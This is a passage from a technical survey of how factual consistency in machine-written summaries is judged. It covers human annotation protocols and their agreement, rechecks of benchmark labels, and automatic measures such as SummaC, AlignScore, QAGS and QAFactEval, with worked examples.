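Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, tried a rating scale in a pilot but dropped it because annotators agreed less and the ratings did not show where the errors were. They instead had three crowdworkers read each sentence within its summary, judge whether it was factual and, if not, choose one or more error types. The researchers illustrate these types with a short text saying that the FDA, the US regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak.

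| Type of error | What a summary might say |
|---|---|
| Relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | "They" expect a delay, with nobody for "they" to refer to |
| Discourse link | Human trials came before DNA sequencing, reversing the real order |
| Out of article | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
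| Grammar | A sentence too garbled to have a meaning |

Annotators judged whether each of 4,942 sentences was factual with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58, and on average 91% of them sided with the majority. Kappa for the type of error was lower, at 0.39, even though it was calculated only on sentences that all three annotators had rejected. Some errors fit several types. For example, calling Sadiq Khan a former mayor is an entity error because it gives him a wrong attribute, but it also adds something that the article does not contain. Counts of errors by type are therefore less reliable than counts of faulty sentences.

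Pagnoni and colleagues also compared the majority's verdicts with one expert's on 201 items and obtained a kappa of 0.86. This looks much better than the AIS result, but a majority of three is less erratic than the individual annotators whom Rashkin and colleagues compared with their experts. Pagnoni's workers had also passed a test, and the researchers kept inserting artificial errors to check their work.

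By majority vote, annotators found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. The XSum summaries came from the same four systems that Maynez and colleagues studied, where counting only unanimous markings gave an average of 77%. Most of the gap probably comes from the voting rule, because 90% are unfaithful when *TRUE* applies a majority vote to the earlier annotations. However, the studies used different samples of articles, and the 90% includes the journalists' sentences. All of these systems date from 2020 or earlier.

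### Ranking summaries against each other

Annotators can also compare summaries instead of scoring them. In best-worst scaling, a person sees several items and picks the best and the worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) explain in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that, with four items, these two choices settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. In their experiment, annotators judged the strength of positive and negative feeling in words and phrases, and best-worst scaling was more reliable than rating for the same number of annotations.

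*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compares ways of asking crowdworkers to judge support. The researchers took 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with a summary of each by four systems, and had three crowdworkers judge each set of four. Some rated every summary from 1 to 5, and others used best-worst scaling, picking the most and least consistent of the four. The researchers also tried a ten-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers said how far apart the best and worst were.

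Alpha in the table measures agreement on individual summaries. Split-half reliability divides the annotations into two groups and correlates the systems' scores in one group with their scores in the other.

| Protocol | CNN/DailyMail, alpha | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point rating | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
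| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, with size of gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Ranking helped most on CNN/DailyMail, where workers gave many summaries a 4 or a 5, because picking a best and a worst made them look for small differences. On XSum, where the systems differed more in quality, rating was as reliable as ranking. When 43 workers repeated their judgements a week later, their ratings on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average.

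No protocol produced good agreement about individual summaries, and the high split-half figures are correlations across only four systems. Ranking suits a developer choosing between systems, but it cannot give users an error rate. Annotators must choose a best summary even when all four contain an error, which would happen often on XSum.

Comparison is still in use. Evaluators for *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared pairs of summaries and reached an alpha of 0.784, although this figure combines accuracy with three other qualities.

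### Dividing long summaries

Long summaries are harder to judge with any of these methods because one verdict has to cover many statements. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% did not include human evaluation of those summaries. Of the 44 that did, 37 collected judgements of the whole summary at once, and only 12 reported agreement between annotators.

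The researchers then compared judging a whole summary with judging its parts, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one condition, three annotators rated each summary as a whole. In the other, three annotators gave a yes or no for each short unit, usually a clause, and the summary's score was the share of units with a yes. Judging the units reduced the standard deviation between annotators, on a 100-point scale, from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories, from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical summaries, and from 11.7 to 9.3 for a version in which the systems could not copy long phrases.

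Part of this improvement arises because an average of twenty yes-or-no answers varies less than one overall rating, even if each answer is unreliable. The two conditions for the stories also used different annotators. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, but the steadier scores are still useful because they allow more precise comparisons of systems from the same number of summaries.

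Judging clauses takes longer, so Krishna and colleagues tested having each annotator judge only a random half of them. These scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did (the rank correlation was 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%. The shortcut worked partly because the systems of the time made many errors. If a summary has only one unsupported clause, at least two of three annotators will see it only half the time, which is too low for the strict rule.

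Judging smaller units requires deciding where to divide the text. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) developed detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents into single facts and revised them several times, but agreement between two people on three of the documents still varied widely. These divisions affect any score based on the share of supported units. If one annotator splits a false sentence into three false facts and another keeps it as one, their scores will differ even though they agree that the whole sentence is false.

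*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, gives annotators strict rules. They answer yes or no about one fact at a time and may not discuss it, look anything up or leave an answer blank. If torn, they choose the answer they would defend and note that the case is borderline. However, the question labelled "faithfulness" is whether the person who wrote the reference minutes thought the fact worth recording. A fact that the transcript fully supports would fail if the minute-taker had left it out, so this score measures relevance more than support.

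### Choosing annotators and helping them

The choice of annotators can matter as much as the task. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 96 language-model summaries of amateur short stories from Reddit. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, called 97% of the summaries faithful, compared with 64% for freelancers from Upwork and 45% for the researchers themselves. The researchers advise against using Mechanical Turk for this kind of judgment. The workers for FRANK also came from Mechanical Turk but matched an expert closely, so testing and monitoring workers may matter more than where they are recruited. Stories are also harder to judge than news, which may explain some of the difference.

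Quality control of this sort is rare, expensive and slow. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a review of 71 papers with human evaluations of summaries, in which only 7 papers described any quality control. For *UniSumEval* (2024), screened crowdworkers judged 2,025 summaries on three qualities, including faithfulness, for more than $30,000, or about $15 per summary. In the AIS study, even experienced annotators needed over four minutes for each news summary and just over one minute for each answer in a conversation.

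Highlighting the passages most likely to contain the evidence is one way to save annotators time. Krishna and colleagues tested this by planting errors in 50 clauses and mixing them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators were 93% accurate without highlights and 92% accurate with them, even when the researchers had chosen the passages by hand. Highlights sped up the first few clauses of a summary, but not later ones, once annotators knew the story. They helped least with unsupported claims, which have no supporting passage to highlight, so annotators still had to read the whole source before rejecting a claim. The 2026 study of conversation summaries nevertheless highlights the quarter of source sentences most similar to each claim.

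Language models can also suggest possible errors to annotators. Subbiah and colleagues first had three freelancers judge every sentence, and they agreed very closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85). New freelancers then judged the summaries with a list of possible errors from GPT-4. This group rejected 76% of the unfaithful summaries on which the first three had been split, while the researchers, working without suggestions, rejected 52%. Some wrong suggestions also persuaded annotators to reject supported summaries. Still, each method found real errors that the others had missed. Despite their close agreement, the first group missed an error in a summary that said the narrator dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, when in the story he lures a woman to dinner to cut out her heart.

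Newer protocols try to get such help without letting the model decide. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* addressed the risk that annotators would simply endorse a model's label. One model defended each sentence, a second attacked it and a third weighed the arguments, but a person made the decision. That person still saw the third model's tentative label, so the risk remains. Ding and colleagues used models only after people had labelled the sentences. Five models judged each sentence, and any disagreement with the human label sent it back for review.

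*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to older datasets, including SummEval. Two of the researchers reviewed summaries on which the original label and two models did not all agree. They worked separately at first, without written guidelines, and gave the same verdict in 88% of cases from one dataset and 83% from the other. But they could see the models' reasons and the exact words the models objected to, while the original annotators had no chance to explain their labels. Because the researchers reviewed only disagreements, they also could not find errors that the annotators and both models had missed.

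## How reliable the human labels are

Researchers validate automatic measures of support against human labels, so wrong labels can make a measure look better or worse than it is. Several groups have therefore rechecked labels in widely used datasets, and all of them found errors. Some found that annotators had marked unsupported claims as supported, while one found mostly the opposite. Much of the difference comes from how each group chose which labels to recheck.

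### Errors that annotators overlook

Three groups judged story summaries for Subbiah and colleagues: freelancers working sentence by sentence, the researchers themselves, and freelancers who saw suggestions from GPT-4. The first group called 63.5% of the summaries faithful. The researchers then combined the errors found by all three groups, leaving out those that people had wrongly marked because of GPT-4's suggestions, and only 37.5% of the summaries still counted as faithful.

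Each method revealed unfaithful summaries that the other two missed: two for the sentence-by-sentence judgments, four for the researchers and six for GPT-4's suggestions. In one of those six, a man turns the protagonist down and calls her a Karen, but in the story it is his husband who calls her that.

The overlap between groups gives a rough idea of how many unfaithful summaries are still missing from the labels. The researchers rejected 24 (69%) of the 35 summaries that the first freelancers had rejected. If they caught the same share of all the unfaithful summaries, their total of 43 implies that there are about 63, compared with 60 in the merged labels. The true number is probably higher than 63, because an error that one group finds hard to spot is likely to be hard for the others too.

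The choice of labels also changed how accurate the automatic measures appeared. The best measure had GPT-4 check one claim at a time. Its balanced accuracy was 67% against the first freelancers' labels, and the researchers' was 69%. A developer could have concluded from these scores that the measure was as good as an expert. Against the merged labels, the measure scored 65% and the researchers 86%. The second comparison favors the researchers, though, because every error they reported was included in the merged labels and so counted as real.

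Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, used model suggestions on a larger scale. They started from DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained the errors in machine-written summaries. They prompted GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could, then checked the lists themselves and removed the false alarms. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had called consistent, only 284 kept that label. The researchers found errors in 128 and set others aside because they could not decide.

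Two researchers independently reviewed 150 of the examples and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.73), but a single person decided each of the others. The new labels probably also still undercount true statements that the source does not contain, because a model that misses these statements can't suggest them to annotators. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues later examined 150 errors that GPT-4o had missed, 102 were of this kind. After they replaced such statements with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of the false ones.

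### Do annotators average?

People who judge a summary as a whole might also notice an error and forgive it. *Averaging Bias* tests whether they call a summary unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported, as the strict rule requires, or accept it if it is mostly right. The benchmarks in the study have only one label per summary, so five open-weight language models judged the individual sentences. Three were versions of Qwen3, and the others were Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B.

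The researchers combined each model's sentence labels in two ways, by taking their minimum, which gives the verdict under the strict rule, and by taking their mean. For a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence, the labels are 1, 1 and 0, so the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. The researchers then checked which correlated better with the human labels across a whole benchmark.

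If the judge never erred and the annotators always followed the strict rule, the minimum would match the human labels exactly, with a correlation of 1. The mean would do worse, but not by much. For summaries of M sentences, each with an independent chance p of being supported, the square of its correlation ρ is

ρ² = M·pᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + p + p² + … + pᴹ⁻¹).

With three sentences and p = 0.9, the correlation is 0.95.

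Errors by the judge can reverse this order, because a single false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean of three sentences by only a third. If the judge in this example gets 15% of sentences wrong, the paper's formulas give a correlation of 0.46 for the minimum and 0.48 for the mean, so perfectly strict annotators would appear to be averaging. The diagnostic is valid only if the judge's error rate is below a threshold that depends on the length of the summaries and the share of supported sentences.

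The researchers calculated this threshold for each benchmark and estimated the error rates by labelling the sentences of 25 summaries from each. The threshold is 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN, which contains news summaries, and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, which consists mostly of answers to questions. DiverSumm (mostly longer summaries of reports, papers, news and meetings) and HaluEval (which also uses news) have no threshold, because under the model's assumptions the minimum would perform better at any error rate below 50%.

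The table gives the results. The correlations are for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B. The last two columns cover summaries that are labeled faithful in the benchmark but in which every judge flagged at least one sentence. One researcher checked the sentences that all five judges had flagged in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fits better | Correlation, minimum | Correlation, mean | Faithful summaries flagged by all judges | Flagged sentences confirmed wrong |
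|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The clearest results come from the two benchmarks least suited to the question. Nobody judged the summaries in HaluEval. HaluEval assumed that the summaries published with the articles were faithful and used ChatGPT to write unfaithful ones. The 24 confirmed sentences suggest that this assumption was often wrong, but they can't show how annotators reach a verdict.

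AggreFact-Other has a different problem. Its texts have about two sentences each, and the software that split them produced so many fragments that the researchers could not label 54% of the units they checked. That left 28 sentences for estimating the judges' error rates. The prompt told the judges to reject a sentence when in doubt, so they may have rejected many fragments, which would make the minimum fit the human labels less well. The researchers also tried the maximum, which accepts a text if at least one sentence is supported. No sensible annotator would follow that rule, but for two of the five judges it fitted the human labels better than the mean did. Judge errors seem a more likely explanation for this than annotators averaging over sentences.

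On AggreFact-CNN, the judges' estimated error rates are between 12% and 16%, which is under the threshold. The researchers write that the 95% confidence intervals are also under it, but in their appendix all five intervals extend past 17.5%. The differences between minimum and mean are also much smaller than the uncertainty in either. On DiverSumm, the result depends on how the judges answer. When the researchers used the judges' confidence instead of a yes or no, the minimum fitted better for three of the five judges, including Qwen3-32B.

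About 60% of the labels in AggreFact-CNN come from datasets whose annotators marked words, sentences or specific errors. Later researchers converted these marks into one label per summary. Because the annotators never gave an overall verdict, they can't have reached one by averaging.

The manual check is more convincing than the correlations, although it was small and the reviewer knew which sentences were suspect. In one accepted summary, Barcelona are six points clear, but in the article their manager is six games from winning the title. Other confirmed errors are less serious, such as a line inviting readers to click for more Manchester United news and a notice that a report will be updated "as events warrant". Annotators may have ignored such lines because they are not really claims about the article's subject.

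In a similar test on smaller units, the researchers took about 10,000 sentences with human labels, had a model split each into roughly five claims, and compared the sentence labels with the judges' verdicts on the claims. For every judge, the mean of the verdicts again fitted the labels better than the minimum did. The researchers also checked 20 sentences that the human labelers had accepted but all five judges had faulted, and only 9 contained a real error. One of the nine reported that a resolution passed unanimously when the transcript had only "the ayes have it". So many false alarms were likely to make the minimum fit worse in any case, because one wrongly faulted claim is enough to lower it.

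Even a flawless version of this diagnostic could not distinguish annotators who average from strict annotators who miss errors. The proof compares averaging annotators with strict ones who never miss an error, but real annotators do. A strict annotator who has a one-in-three chance of missing each error, independently of the others, will accept a third of the summaries with one error and a ninth of those with two. This annotator's labels would vary with the number of errors, much as an average does. The two problems need different remedies. Asking for a verdict on each sentence and taking the minimum would stop annotators from averaging, but the first group in Subbiah and colleagues' study worked this way and still missed many errors.

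Whichever explanation is right, *Averaging Bias* warns of a problem in comparing automatic measures. If the human labels don't penalize small errors, a measure that doesn't penalize them either will match the labels more closely than one that applies the strict rule.

### Labels that reject too much

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for human labels that were wrong in either direction. They assembled 1,749 claims, each with a document, from 14 datasets. Four language models judged every claim, and at least one model contradicted the human label on about 40% of the claims. Another model checked the reasoning behind these verdicts for completeness, coherence and soundness, and the reasoning passed all three checks for 344 claims. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 claims, along with the model's reasoning, and recorded whether the reasoning was correct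 and whether any point was debatable.

They concluded that the label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous, so the original annotators were clearly right in only a fifth of the disputes. The corrected labels and the undisputed items make up the CLEARFACTS benchmark, and the ambiguous items make up a second benchmark, GRAYFACTS.

A clear majority of the 117 corrections must have changed "unsupported" to "supported", because the number of supported items grew by about 20 even though the researchers had removed ambiguous ones, while the number of unsupported items fell by 180. The check in *Averaging Bias* could not have found these mistakes, since it covered only texts that already had a favourable label. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o for errors, so they mostly found errors. Seo and colleagues used a neutral prompt on a mixed set of claims,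 so their result is a better guide to the direction of mistakes, at least for the kinds of claims they kept.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, dropped from second place to fifth out of nine. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. Scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to supported and unsupported items. MiniCheck's score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4.

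Some of this change is built into the procedure, because every corrected label moved to an answer that a language model had given. A model that reasons like the four used to select the disputed claims will therefore gain more than others. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but two of them came from OpenAI, as did o1. The same selection explains why o1 scored only 9.4 on GRAYFACTS while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. A claim could enter GRAYFACTS only if a strong model's answer had differed from its label, so other strong models were bound to score badly there. Seo and colleagues suspect that the original datasets handled borderline cases differently, which may also be true.

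Nobody inspected the other 1,405 items. On most of them all four models agreed with the label, and any mistake the models shared with the annotators remains uncorrected. Seo and colleagues also caution against applying their estimate that 16% of items are faulty or ambiguous to the original datasets, because they had filtered the claims beforehand.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, compared the labels on 160 items from each of four datasets in the *TRUE* collection with the combined verdicts of four language models. Two of the researchers then judged every item on which the models and the label disagreed. They saw neither answer, which reduced the risk that they would defer to the models. In the news summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, the models disagreed with 39.4% of the labels. The researchers found 16.9% of all the labels to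 be wrong, so the models were right in about 43% of the disputes. The share of wrong labels was 21.2% for replies in conversations, 8.1% for fact-checking claims and 6.2% for paraphrases.

Some of the 16.9% may come from the majority rule that *TRUE* used to convert the labels, and not from the annotators.

The models' confidence was a good guide to which labels needed checking. When the models were more than 95% sure of an answer that contradicted the label, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%. The error rates for the samples are minimums, because Nahum and colleagues accepted every label that the models agreed with.

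### Oversight or different readings

More careful work removes much of the disagreement between annotators, as it should if the disagreement is only noise. For example, three researchers who judged story summaries initially agreed on only 46% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

Discussion was less successful for Bao and colleagues, whose annotators mostly specialised in detecting hallucinations. When the annotators worked alone, Krippendorff's alpha was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their differences and were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident. Alpha rose to 0.75 on summaries labelled either consistent or unwanted, but was 0.68 when "benign" additions counted as consistent and 0.58 when "questionable" content formed a third category. After discussion, the annotators agreed much better about clear errors than about borderline content.

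Two of the rechecking studies give a rough estimate of how many cases remain unclear. Seo and colleagues classed 9% of their claims as ambiguous, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped 181 summaries, or 11%, because they could not reach a verdict. In one of the dropped summaries, the astronaut Chris Hadfield "left" the space station, while the source had only "the time came for his departure". In another, an accident was "serious", while the source mentioned that the injured people needed hospital treatment, and more careful checking would not settle whether that makes an accident serious.

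Seo and colleagues sorted their ambiguous claims by cause.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | In the document | In the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | A photographer called only "Richardson" | Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The betting company Paddy Power explains that a tweet was a joke and meant no offence | Paddy Power apologises |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | A phonetic symbol in a table of the Araona language's consonants | The language has the Spanish ñ |
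| Numerical | 10.1% | An average weight of 197.9 pounds | Around 198 pounds |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these. The apology is a good example of a claim that people can really read differently, because people use such statements both to apologise and to avoid apologising. The weight is a poor example, since 197.9 is around 198 by any ordinary standard. A claim could count as ambiguous because one of two reviewers saw something debatable, so the 9% probably includes some claims that reviewers marked too cautiously.

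It helps if the label records why an item is ambiguous. Bao and colleagues' "questionable" label requires annotators to guess what others would think, and Ding and colleagues found mistakes in annotators' use of the "questionable" and "benign" labels. In Ding and colleagues' own scheme, a sentence is ambiguous only if it has at least two readings that lead to different labels. For example, one summary says a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports the sentence if 2007 refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move. Another person can check that reasoning, but a bare "questionable" label gives them no reasoning to check.

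Sometimes the readings are clear and people differ only on how strict to be. In models, this standard can shift easily. Seo and colleagues gave twelve models nine worked examples of the task, and eleven of the models scored higher on CLEARFACTS, with o1 reaching the top score of 88.7. The examples also made o1 much stricter on ambiguous claims. In each of the three largest categories of ambiguity, it accepted 81% to 87% of the claims without the examples and 53% to 60% with them. The claims and documents were the same both times, so the verdicts depended on more than the evidence.

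Removing ambiguous items makes a test cleaner, but it can also remove much of what systems write. Before looking for wrong labels, Seo and colleagues had a model discard any claim that was not clear by itself, a deliberately strict filter. Of 100 claims sampled from RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied sources, 15 passed. One discarded claim reported that "it" had four stars out of five from three reviews, though a reader with the rest of the answer would know what "it" was. The resulting test, CLEARFACTS, therefore measures how well a checker handles claims that make sense alone, which is easier than checking sentences in a real answer.

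## How automatic measures of support work

*TRUE* gives an example of what an automatic measure should catch. According to a news report, Phyllis Schlafly, a leading figure in the US conservative movement, died at 92, but a machine summary of the report reads "US conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly has died at the age of 87". The age is the only error, and anyone with both texts can see it. Automatic measures differ mainly in how they compare the two texts, and most of their weaknesses appear only when the source is longer than a sentence.

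### Scoring pairs of sentences

An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs three probabilities, for entailment, neutral and contradiction, which add up to 1. Researchers measure support by using the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. For the Schlafly pair, a good model might output 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95 (all probabilities for this example are illustrative). Most measures keep only the entailment probability, so the summary scores 0.02. A summary that added a cause of death would also score low, because most of the probability would go to neutral.

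This pair is easy because NLI models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found in *SummaC* that such models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. They also give an example of failure on a much shorter document, in which a model gives a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entails a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supports the summary's third sentence. Training on sentence pairs rarely requires a model to search a long premise or to reject a hypothesis that is only partly supported.

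SummaC therefore pairs every document sentence with every summary sentence and runs the model on each pair. The table shows the entailment probabilities for the same example.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
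| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest probability in each column, which is the strongest support for that summary sentence, and averages these to get 0.67. The 0.04 shows where the error is, but the average partly hides it. If the Schlafly sentence were one of ten and the other nine scored 0.98, the summary would score 0.88. *TRUE* suggests taking the minimum instead, which would give 0.02 but would also reject more good summaries.

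Taking the maximum over the document causes other problems. If each irrelevant sentence has an independent 1% chance of scoring high by mistake, an article with 50 of them has about a 40% chance of at least one false high score. The maximum also ignores contradictions. If a sentence about a speech Schlafly gave at 87 gets a middling entailment score, and no other sentence in the report scores higher, the summary gets that score even though another sentence flatly contradicts the summary.

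The second version of SummaC relies less on a single match. It counts how many of a column's scores fall into each of 50 equal ranges and uses a small trained layer to turn these counts into a score. On six datasets with human labels, this raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%. However, users can no longer trace a low score to a particular source sentence.

Better training data can give some of the same improvement as splitting the texts. With an NLI model trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, comparing whole texts gave a balanced accuracy of 56.4% and the simpler version of SummaC gave 70.3%. Laban and colleagues also tried a model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits in which a small change to the premise often decides whether it supports the claim. Both methods reached 72.1% with this model. Insensitivity to small differences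 seems to have caused much of the error that had looked like an effect of text length.

### When the evidence is spread out

A measure that sees one source sentence at a time cannot combine evidence from two. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, had already rejected sentence-by-sentence checking for this reason, and also because a sentence may contain a pronoun that only makes sense in context. Many later measures compromise by dividing the source into longer chunks, d₁ to d_K. The score of a claim c is then

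score(c) = max { M(c, d₁), M(c, d₂), …, M(c, d_K) },

where M is any model that scores a claim against a passage. AlignScore, a widely used measure, works this way. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains, it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages the results. A Russian version, described in *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025), follows the same steps with overlapping chunks.

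The formula works only if a single chunk contains all the evidence. Imagine a long obituary that gives Schlafly's birth as August 1924 in its first paragraph and her death as September 2016 in its last, and never states her age. Together the two paragraphs entail that she died at 92, but neither does so alone. A model might give the claim 0.05 against the first chunk and 0.04 against the last, for a score of 0.05. The measure would then reject a correct claim, and it would give the false claim that she died at 87 about the same score, because neither chunk alone contradicts it. Overlapping chunks don't help unless the two passages are close together.

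Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, looked for signs of this problem in six measures. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences, added neighbouring sentences to each to form passages, and took the highest score among the passages. On summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, widening each passage from one sentence to five raised AlignScore's average from 0.36 to 0.64. The average for the simpler version of SummaC rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, so its NLI model made little use of the extra text.

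Mujahid and colleagues also found that most measures gave lower scores to claims that resembled many parts of a judgment or story, such as general statements about the plot. The pattern reversed for answers drawn from several scientific papers, perhaps because the same fact appears in more than one paper. These results fit the idea that scattered evidence lowers scores. But the researchers had no human labels for these summaries, so some of the low-scoring claims may have been unsupported.

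### Asking questions about both texts

A measure can generate questions from the summary and check whether the source gives the same answers, instead of comparing sentences. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) does this with a measure called QAGS. It picks names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers, and a language model writes questions to match. After removing duplicates, very short questions and questions that the summary can't answer, QAGS keeps the 20 most probable. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average word overlap between each pair of answers.

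For the Schlafly summary, three of the questions might be these.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has died? | Phyllis Schlafly | Phyllis Schlafly | 1.00 |
| At what age did Phyllis Schlafly die? | 87 | 92 | 0.00 |
| Who was Phyllis Schlafly? | US conservative activist | a leading figure in the US conservative movement | 0.44 |

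Overlap is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers, leaving out "a" and "the". The summary scores 0.48. With the right age, it would score 0.81, still losing points for a harmless paraphrase. The questions show which part of the summary is wrong, but an average over 20 of them can hide a single error. *TRUE* found this in a summary that says the wife of François Fillon, a French presidential candidate, was accused of working illegally. The source says she was accused of being paid for fake work. Most of the questions had the same answer in both texts, so the summary scored well.

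Two related measures answer each question only from the source. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) hides a phrase in the summary, such as "87", turns the rest of the sentence into a question, and compares the answer found in the source with the hidden phrase. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) keeps this design but tests alternatives for each step and shows how each step can fail.

The first step is choosing phrases in the summary to ask about. When QAFactEval used only named entities, it found about three phrases per summary instead of more than ten, and its balanced accuracy on validation data fell from 77.5% to 66.4%. Asking about noun phrases covers more of the summary but can miss an error in a verb. If a summary said Schlafly was recovering at her home in Missouri but the source said she died there, the question "Where is Schlafly recovering?" might still get the answer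 "her home in Missouri" from the source.

The next step is to write the question. A correct summary in the study reports that the football pundit Paul Merson is unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. One model generated the question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", and the answer drawn from the article scored only 0.30. Another model generated a clumsy question that copied more of the summary, and the answer scored 1.00. Longer, less natural questions generally worked better because they gave the answering model more information.

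The answering model may return an answer even when the source has none. Durmus and colleagues quote a summary in which the world's oldest person "died on March 5, 1898", which the article gives as her date of birth. If the question is when she died, a model that has to pick a date from the article may well pick that one, and the error will count as a match. QAFactEval therefore uses a model to check whether the source can answer the question, and scores the answer as zero if it can't. This prevents some errors but causes others. In one case, the model classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable from an article about the rock band Twisted Sister, although the article reports that the band will perform two shows.

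Finally, the measure has to compare the answers. Counting shared words penalises synonyms, so Fabbri and colleagues trained a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Replacing this model with word overlap lowered balanced accuracy from 77.5% to 71.7%. Changing the model that answers the questions made much less difference.

All these steps take time. In tests by Laban and colleagues on the same graphics card, two question-based measures processed 23 and 34 documents a minute, while SummaC processed more than 430.

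### Questions that also find omissions

Questions generated from the summary cannot reveal what it leaves out. *Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) adapts earlier work on clinical summaries into a method that generates questions from both the source and the summary. A language model writes yes-or-no questions, usually ten per text, whose correct answer according to that text is always yes. It then uses the other text to answer them with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The method calculates three scores from these answers.

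- Coverage is 100 minus the percentage of source questions to which the summary gives no answer, so it falls when the summary omits something.
- Conformity is 100 minus the percentage of source questions that get a "no" from the summary.
- Consistency is 100 minus the percentage of summary questions to which the source gives no answer, so it falls when the summary adds something.

For Schlafly, the source question "Did she die at her home in Missouri?" is answered "I don't know" using the summary, which lowers coverage. The source question "Did she die at the age of 92?" is answered "no", which lowers conformity. But if the source is long, its ten questions may not include one about her age. The summary question "Did she die at the age of 87?" would still be answered "no" using the source, but that answer wouldn't affect any of the three scores, because consistency counts only unanswered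 questions and conformity counts only questions from the source. Someone reading only the scores might therefore miss the contradiction, though it would be visible in the individual answers.

Coverage also depends heavily on length. In tests on news, the model with the shortest summaries, which cut the word count by 83%, had 42% coverage, while other models reached up to 59%. A good short summary leaves many questions about its source unanswered, and the score does not distinguish important questions from trivial ones.

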